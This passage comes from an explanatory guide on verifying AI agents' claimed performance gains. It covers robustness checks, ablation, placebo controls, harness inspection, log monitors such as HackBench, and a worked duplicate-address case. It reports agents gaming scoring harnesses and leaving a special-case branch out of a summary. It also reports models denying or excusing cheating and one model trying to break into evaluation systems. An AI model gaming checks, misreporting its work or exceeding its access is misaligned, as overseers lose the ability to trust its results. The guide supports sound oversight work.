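Both procedures withhold information from the optimizer that a legitimate search could use, such as which test case is slow. They need a large random sample of cases, so they would help little with a kernel harness that has three configurations. They also can't detect a bug in the scoring program, because the bug raises the score on any case it scores.

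### Varying what should not matter

Robustness analysis repeats a measurement after changing conditions that should not affect the result. Rerunning with new random seeds reveals lucky runs, and testing on other hardware would have shown that the evolved circuit worked on only one chip.

Changing a simulator's settings can expose errors in its physics. The method behind Karl Sims's impossible swimmers adds energy in proportion to $h^2$ at each time step of length $h$. A simulated second contains $1/h$ steps, so the energy added per second is proportional to $h$, and halving the step halves it. A creature that depends on this added energy should slow down noticeably, while one that really swims should hardly change.

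Experiment size is another condition to vary, particularly in AI research. Developers choose training data by training a small model on each candidate dataset and comparing the results. They usually use the same settings for every dataset, which is meant to make the comparison fair. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that using the same settings can lead developers to pick the wrong dataset.

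One study compared the DCLM dataset with a version that had more repeated text removed. A small model did better with the original at one common learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, but did better with the less repetitive version at a slightly higher rate. Each dataset suits a different rate, and the developers of a full-sized model would tune the rate to whichever dataset they chose.

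A single training step shows how the ranking can flip. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $g$ the slope of the error on the training data and $g_v$ the slope of the error on the test data. If $H$ describes how the slope of the test error changes, then one step changes the test error by about

$$-\eta\, g_v \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first term measures how well the training data point the model in a useful direction, and the second measures the effect of curvature, which can make a long step overshoot. In an invented example, dataset A changes the error by $-2\eta + 10\eta^2$ and dataset B by $-1.5\eta + 2\eta^2$. A reduces the error more than B at $\eta = 0.02$ (0.036 versus 0.029), but less at $\eta = 0.1$ (0.10 versus 0.13).

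As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a tiny learning rate, 10 to 100 times below the usual one, so that the first term dominates. This produces worse small models, but they are only used to rank the datasets. In a test with 23 datasets, the researchers compared the rankings from three kinds of small model with the ranking from a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement, was below 0.75 at the usual learning rates and above 0.92 at the low ones.

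That is strong evidence for models of the sizes tested, and it took more than 20,000 training runs to gather. But the largest model had a billion parameters, and the mathematical proof covers only a much simpler kind of model. Developers of far larger models would still need some larger runs to confirm that the ranking holds.

Each variation requires another run. The method misses any fault present in every variation, such as a kernel that returns stored answers on every machine and with every seed. It can also reject a real gain that holds only under some conditions, because somebody has to judge which conditions should not matter.

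### Testing the supposed cause

A gain may survive many variations even if nobody knows what caused it. In an *ablation*, researchers remove the supposed cause and see whether the gain disappears. If an agent credits its speedup to better use of memory, but the program is just as fast without that change, the speedup must come from something else.

Ablation can't distinguish a genuine mechanism from an exploit, since removing a store of answers also makes the speedup disappear. It can also miss causes when either of two changes is enough to produce the gain, because removing one at a time leaves the gain intact and makes both look useless. Ablation takes about one run per component.

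Researchers can check a test by removing something a person would need to answer it. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 reports that simple classifiers could exploit patterns in the answer options of multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. At least half of MMMU Pro, a test meant to require understanding images, can be answered correctly without the image. A higher score on such a test may mean only that a model has become better at using these patterns.

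A placebo control, such as training on random rewards, detects gains that come from the rest of the procedure. It requires at least one more full run, and usually several, because placebo results can vary widely.

Shuffling the labels is a similar control for prediction. Hardt illustrates a trap called Freedman's paradox with a researcher who wants to explain blood pressure by diet. The researcher searches hundreds of foods for those that correlate with blood pressure, then fits a model to data from the same people. The result can look statistically significant even if diet has no effect. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the blood-pressure readings among the people and repeat every step, including the choice of foods. If the shuffled data give nearly as good a fit, the original fit is poor evidence of a link.

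Shuffling the labels takes little time when the model is quick to fit, but it misses shortcuts that depend on the labels being in the right place. In *BAITBENCH*, for example, shuffling would destroy the offsets of the recurring sources along with the genuine pattern, so a program that relied on those offsets would score no better than chance and pass the check.

Researchers can also use the supposed mechanism to predict something they have not yet measured. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed criteria for grading writing, and these criteria favoured expert human authors over AI models. They reasoned that if the criteria measured quality, the humans' lead should be largest for the best papers. Against GPT-5.6, the lead was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium-quality papers and 0.37 for low-quality papers.

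The result supports the criteria, but criteria that rewarded some other habit of good authors could produce the same ranking. A prediction is more convincing when rival explanations imply a different result, and when researchers write the prediction down before they measure. This check usually requires one new experiment and enough thought to find a prediction that could fail.

### A second instrument

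A second measure of the same thing can catch errors in the first, as long as the two have different weaknesses. In the docking study, a second scoring formula caught about half of the molecules that failed in the laboratory. Adding a second measure can require anything from a few lines of code to a separate experiment.

A program that counts words can detect a change that an AI judge's score doesn't show. Li and colleagues trained a model to continue stories and rewarded it for high marks from an AI judge using their criteria. Its score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10 for the human authors. Over the same training, its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories.

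After features such as sentence length and number of paragraphs were added to the reward, the average sentence fell to 20 words and the judge's score stayed at 8.2. But once a measure is part of the reward, the model optimizes it too, so the measure is no longer an independent check.

Another of their experiments used a second check to interpret an ambiguous score. AI agents built tests for other agents, and the loop favoured tests on which the other agents scored low. A low score can mean that a test is hard or that it is broken, so an AI judge also examined each version. In one run, the fifth version had the lowest score so far, 47.4, but the judge found it infeasible. The loop went back to the third version, and by the eighth it had reached 43.5 with the judge's approval. A model that had played no part in the loop scored 39.1 on the final version, so the test was also hard for a model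 the agent had not built it against.

The judge also found answers in files that the test-takers could read. From the scores alone, this leak would have looked like a test that was too easy. However, the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, wrote the tests, attempted them and judged them. It could easily overlook the same flaw in all three roles, and a judge from another developer might notice it.

### Inspecting the harness, code and logs

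Inspection means looking directly for the cause of a gain. The best time to inspect a harness is before the search begins. Li and colleagues read the scoring programs of 12 AI research tasks and described a way to exploit each one. A task about serving a language model to many users measured speed but not answer quality, so a program could score well by returning made-up text. In another task, a hopping robot collected about 1,000 points by standing still without falling.

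Reading a harness takes a person hours, but an AI agent can now do some of the work. shash42 asked OpenAI's Codex to look for shortcuts in a new dataset, and the results led the team to redesign its evaluation. That is only one example of success. This kind of audit will miss any flaw that neither the person nor the agent thinks of.

After an optimization, the easiest check on a program is to search its code for special cases. In the kernel study, Gallego found that one text search for branches on the test settings would flag every kernel that had exploited the test through an explicit branch. It would miss the kernel that slowed to a third of its original speed in an untested mode and the one with a slightly wrong constant, because neither had such a branch. The search can also flag good code. Opus 4.7 wrote a separate branch for each of three announced settings of a hash function and tuned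 them all equally, and its gain held up.

A log monitor reads the record of what an agent did. Li and colleagues built HackBench to measure how well AI models do this job. It uses 169 logs of AI research agents, each containing at least one exploit. In 41 logs the agents committed the exploits themselves, and in the other 128 the researchers used a model to insert them and adjust the later output to match. The median log has 264 commands, only one of which is part of an exploit. The monitor has to identify exactly which commands are part of an exploit.

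| Monitor | Exploit commands found (%) | Flagged commands that were exploits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.6 | 54.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 65.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.6 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38.4 | 44.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

On average, the best monitor missed more than a quarter of the exploit commands in a log. This figure may understate the monitor's practical value, because finding one of several exploit commands is enough to make someone look at a run more closely. But the benchmark has no honest logs, so it can't be used to measure how often a monitor would flag an honest run. The naturally occurring exploits may also be easier than average to find, because GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the candidates and any exploit it overlooked was left out.

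Asking the agent whether it cheated takes almost no effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in July 2026 after cybersecurity tests in which models had attempted to cheat. The models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they reported the action but said it was permitted, and in those cases they may have misunderstood the rules.

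An admission is more useful than a denial. Suppose 30 of 100 gains come from exploits, and agents admit to half of those and never confess falsely. All 15 admissions are then correct, but 15 of the 85 gains without an admission also come from exploits.

The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide to whether they were cheating either. They often cheated without discussing it. Claude Opus 4.7 decided how much to write before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

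AISI combines an AI log monitor with people who read the logs. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and compared it with cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds on cheating. People review the logs behind all of its published capability results, which makes those results more trustworthy but slower to produce. Ordinary computer security can help too. When a configuration error made a task impossible, a model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

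### Checking an eightfold gain

Suppose an AI agent has rewritten a delivery company's program for finding duplicate addresses, and the running time on a test file of 100,000 addresses has fallen from 40 seconds to 5. The company starts with the checks that take the least work because they may make the others unnecessary.

In the first few minutes, an engineer runs both versions several times with the same settings. A debugging option was slowing the old version, which takes 20 seconds without it, so the gain is at most fourfold. Reading the file and writing the results take half a second, so the new version's time of 5 seconds is possible, but a time of 0.2 seconds would have proved that something was wrong.

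The engineer spends the next hour checking the harness and the code. The harness compares the complete output with the old program's, so a program can't pass by skipping addresses. But when the engineer searches the code for special cases, she finds a branch for files with exactly 100,000 addresses, which the agent left out of its summary. Without this branch, the new program takes 8 seconds, a 2.5-fold gain.

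That afternoon, the engineer tries files the agent has never seen. They have irregular lengths close to 100,000 and come from a country with a different address format. The results are correct, and the new program is still about 2.5 times as fast.

The next day, the engineer tests the agent's explanation that a new index lets the program compare only similar addresses. Putting the old search method back raises the time to 19 seconds, so the index accounts for nearly all of the gain. The old method compares every address with every other, so doubling the file should quadruple its time. With the index, the time should only about double. The engineer writes down predictions of 80 seconds for the old program and 16 for the new one, then measures 78 and 17.

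Finally, the company uses the new program in its nightly processing for a week. Finding duplicates used to take half of the running time. The whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage should grow as the company adds addresses.
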